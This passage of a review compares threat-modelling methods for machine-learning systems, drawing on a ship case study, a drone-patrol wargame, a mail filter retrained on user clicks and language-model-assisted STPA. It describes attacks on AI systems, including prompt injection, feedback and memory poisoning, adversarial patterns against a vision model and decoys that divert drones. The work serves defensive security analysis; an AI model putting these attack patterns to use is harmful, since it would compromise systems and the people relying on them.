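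Some scores depend on how the researchers matched each method's threats to the OWASP categories. The AIaaS framework got credit for data poisoning, which it does not list explicitly, because an analyst could treat it as tampering. It got no credit for prompt injection, although it includes attacks that manipulate inputs to change a model's behaviour. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say they left out doubtful matches, but a more generous reader could have credited the framework with four categories instead of three.

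A tick in the poisoning row is also weak evidence that an analyst considered feedback, because naming the risk earns the same credit as working out that false ratings would build up over six retrainings. The company buys its models ready-made, so its system could not be used to test whether the methods help with poisoned retraining.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the three methods and their results. They rated each method on seven aspects, including whether it found important threats, how much effort regular use would take, and whether it found anything they would otherwise have missed. ThreatFinderAI had the best average rating on every aspect. All three methods got their lowest ratings for finding threats that arise from how people and technology interact, which fits the missing OWASP categories.

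The team considered prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable findings. One member said the team "wouldn't have caught that on our own", referring to data leaks through cloud services. This is reasonable evidence that a development team can learn something from a component list. The ratings for effort are much weaker evidence, because none of the seven had applied any of the methods and they were guessing from a report. The diagram experiment with students had already shown that opinions can differ widely from performance.

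### STRIDE and STPA-Sec on the same ship

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applies all three methods to the same model of a computer-controlled ship. The model includes navigation devices, a bridge controller, an engine controller, propulsion, cargo management and the ballast tanks, which hold water to keep the ship balanced. In CORAS, experts brainstorm threats and draw how these could lead to harm.

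The researchers applied STPA-Sec to the engine controller's command to start the ballast pump. They found 17 ways this command could be unsafe, including wrong settings, delayed feedback and a pump that runs for too long. In some of these cases, every part works as designed, but the engine controller acts on wrong information from the bridge. The method did not help them find out how an attacker could take over the engine controller, and the causes it prompts analysts to consider did not include breaches of confidentiality.

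STRIDE, by contrast, gave the researchers an orderly list of attacks on each component but did not cover safety risks. They recommend using the STRIDE threats as input to the other two methods. For example, a team could use STRIDE to identify the threat of an attacker posing as the engine controller, then use STPA-Sec to show that a false command to the pump could unbalance the ship.

Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) similarly found that threat modelling with data flow diagrams complemented STPA-Sec better than alternatives such as misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse a system.

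Sahay and colleagues also say that STPA-Sec uncovers more hazardous situations at the design stage. They may be right, but they do not report how many threats each method found or missed, or how many hours each took. The same researchers carried out all three analyses. When two student teams used STRIDE on parts of one system, one found 53 threats and the other found 8, so a single group's results cannot show which method generally finds more. The comparison by Yu and colleagues on a digital car key, described earlier, has the same weakness.

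The ship study is better evidence about the kinds of threat each method leads analysts to consider. On this point, its results are consistent with the earlier STRIDE and STPA-Sec analyses of the mail filter. According to Sahay and colleagues, none of the three methods accounts for how easy a component is to attack or how skilled the attacker is, so the person leading the analysis has to add these factors.

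### Attackers and defenders who both used STPA-Sec

A more demanding test is to have another team try to defeat the defences. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes such an exercise at the Software Engineering Institute. In the exercise, one operator supervises drones that patrol the edge of a military base. An AI agent turns the operator's wishes into missions, and a vision model looks for intruders. The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences, while the attacking team planned its attacks with a modified version of the method.

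The attackers did not know how the defenders had built the system. They started from the functions any such drone needs, like following a route, avoiding obstacles and reporting what it sees, and worked out which failures would cause harm. Every function they identified existed in the real design. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. The hazards they identified also largely matched, though the defenders missed that a drone might become uncontrollable.

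The attackers came up with 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and eleven failed.

The exercise included three ways to stop a drone from reporting an intruder. In one, the attackers dressed as friendly soldiers, which failed because the defenders had given their own people machine-readable tags. In another, intruders wore patterns that confuse the vision model. The defenders had considered retraining the model and processing its images, but only a practical test could show whether these defences would work. The outcomes therefore seem to rest at least partly on the teams' judgement rather than on trials with real drones.

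The third attack succeeded. The drones automatically investigate ambiguous signals, so the attackers create some in one place to draw a drone off its route, then approach from another. The drone, the sensors and the vision model can all work correctly during this attack, because it exploits the rule that changes a drone's route after an uncertain detection.

The attacking team found the diversion using a version of STPA-Sec. The defending team had also used STPA-Sec, with full knowledge of the design, but had no defence against the diversion. The method can therefore help a team find such a threat, but doesn't guarantee it. A STRIDE team might have listed decoys as false sensor input, but no team used STRIDE, so the exercise cannot show which method would have helped the defenders more.

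Some of the other attacks would build up over time. One would poison the language model's memory with false alarms, and another would exhaust the operator with alerts from all the drones. These are closer to feedback poisoning than anything in the student experiments or the ship study.

The wargame and the student study also define a miss differently. Scandariato and colleagues counted omissions from a catalogue, while Walsh and colleagues counted attacks that a rival team invented. Comparing the defenders' 11 missed attacks out of 21 with the students' 64% therefore doesn't show that STPA-Sec misses less. The wargame's measure is better for an adaptive attacker, but the wargame involved only one pair of teams.

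### Cheaper STPA with language models

STPA needs experienced analysts and a lot of time, but neither the ship comparison nor the wargame reports that time in hours. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that language models could make the method practical for ordinary software teams. They tried a modified version of STPA on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using OpenAI's now dated GPT-4o.

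The model helped the researchers list 20 groups of people with a stake in the chatbot, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or dangerous conditions. The researchers say they would not otherwise have thought of many of the hazards, including this one.

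The model generated 10 to 15 possible controls for each hazard. The researchers chose three hazards to pursue, then used the model to examine what could go wrong with the new controls. For example, developers might install a new version of the language model without checking how it works with the rest of the system. The analysis also showed that the researchers' first monitoring plan was naive, because nothing ensured that anyone would look at the dashboard.

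The computing costs two dollars, but most of the expense is the time people spend reviewing the output. Reading all 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take over 19 hours, nearly as long as the average student team spent on its whole STRIDE analysis in the first two years. The model can do much of the merging, but someone has to check that it has not merged two hazards that need different defences. Hong and colleagues accept that developers must still judge which suggestions are relevant and important.

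The quality of the hazards is also a concern, since one of the 50 is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing feature rather than a dangerous state. Tracing every later finding back to a hazard would be much harder with 50 hazards than with the mail filter's three. Hong and colleagues present their work as a position paper with an example and do not compare the list with one from experienced analysts, so it is unclear how many important hazards the model missed. The example also has no attacker, and a language model that lists accidents well may be worse at planning a spammer's next move.

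### What practitioners do and lack

Few studies examine how organisations carry out threat modelling (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024, *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*). Some of the available work predates the wide use of language models. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw a machine learning project and where someone could attack it.

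The participants often mixed up attacks on learning with ordinary security problems. Someone might start by explaining how an attacker could fool a model and end up talking about encryption keys. But they thought about whole workflows with several components, whereas most academic research at the time studied one model in isolation. More than a third felt unsure about attacks on machine learning. Of the 14 who completed a questionnaire, 13 listed performance among their company's goals for AI and only 6 listed security.

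These answers suggest that developers would not find it strange to analyse a pipeline as a whole, but they do not show that developers could do it well. The sample was also narrow. None of the companies had more than 200 employees, and two large multinationals refused to take part after assessing the risks.

Teams that release software in short cycles have trouble even with the ordinary methods. According to *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), Bernsmed and colleagues identified 21 challenges to threat modelling in such teams. Mbaka and Tuma report that the study's interviewees, at four organisations, still agreed that threat modelling made their products more secure.

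The developers in the 2026 company study wanted checklists and templates, a short training session, clear responsibility for each threat, and a link to the ticket system they already used. This supports the argument that component lists are easier to use because each row can go to a team that can act on it. A finding such as "the clicks are both the training data and the test" is harder to turn into a ticket because it involves the click team, the training team and the people who approve new filters. Someone would first have to divide it into tasks, such as asking staff to label a separate set of test messages.

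### Testing the methods on a pipeline that learns

These studies can show how long people take to list threats, how much their lists vary and which kinds of threat a method tends to bring out. No participant analysed a system that retrains on its users' feedback, so the studies can't establish which method works best on one. No participant used a state-based model either, so there is no data on how often ordinary engineers can write a usable rule for how a system's state changes, or how many hours it takes them.

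A fair test could use the mail filter. The organisers would build a working copy and prepare a set of attacks before the teams began. These should include false clicks and stolen filter files, which any method ought to find, but also the plan in which a spammer combines clicks with test messages to time a bulk mailing. The organisers would then run the attacks on the copy to see which ones worked and how soon.

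The organisers would then have to score both the threats each team lists and its forecasts of when an attack would succeed. Two teams could both list false clicks, but only one might realise that an attacker who supplies 30% of the training mail gets through at the eighth retraining. Supporters of state-based modelling claim such forecasts as its main advantage, which a count of threats would not measure. The count is still necessary because a team might also find a threat that needs no forecast, such as a leak from the duplicate remover.

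Such a test would need many teams because results vary so much between them. In the first two years of the student study, teams found 21 correct threats on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. By a standard calculation, that much variation means each method would need about 30 teams for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of ten threats. Comparing two methods would take about 60 teams and, at 25 hours per team, about 1,500 hours. Each team could instead use both methods on two different pipelines, in random order, which would remove much of the variation between teams. The drawback is that people who have just drawn a control structure may notice feedback loops in their next data flow diagram that they would otherwise have missed.
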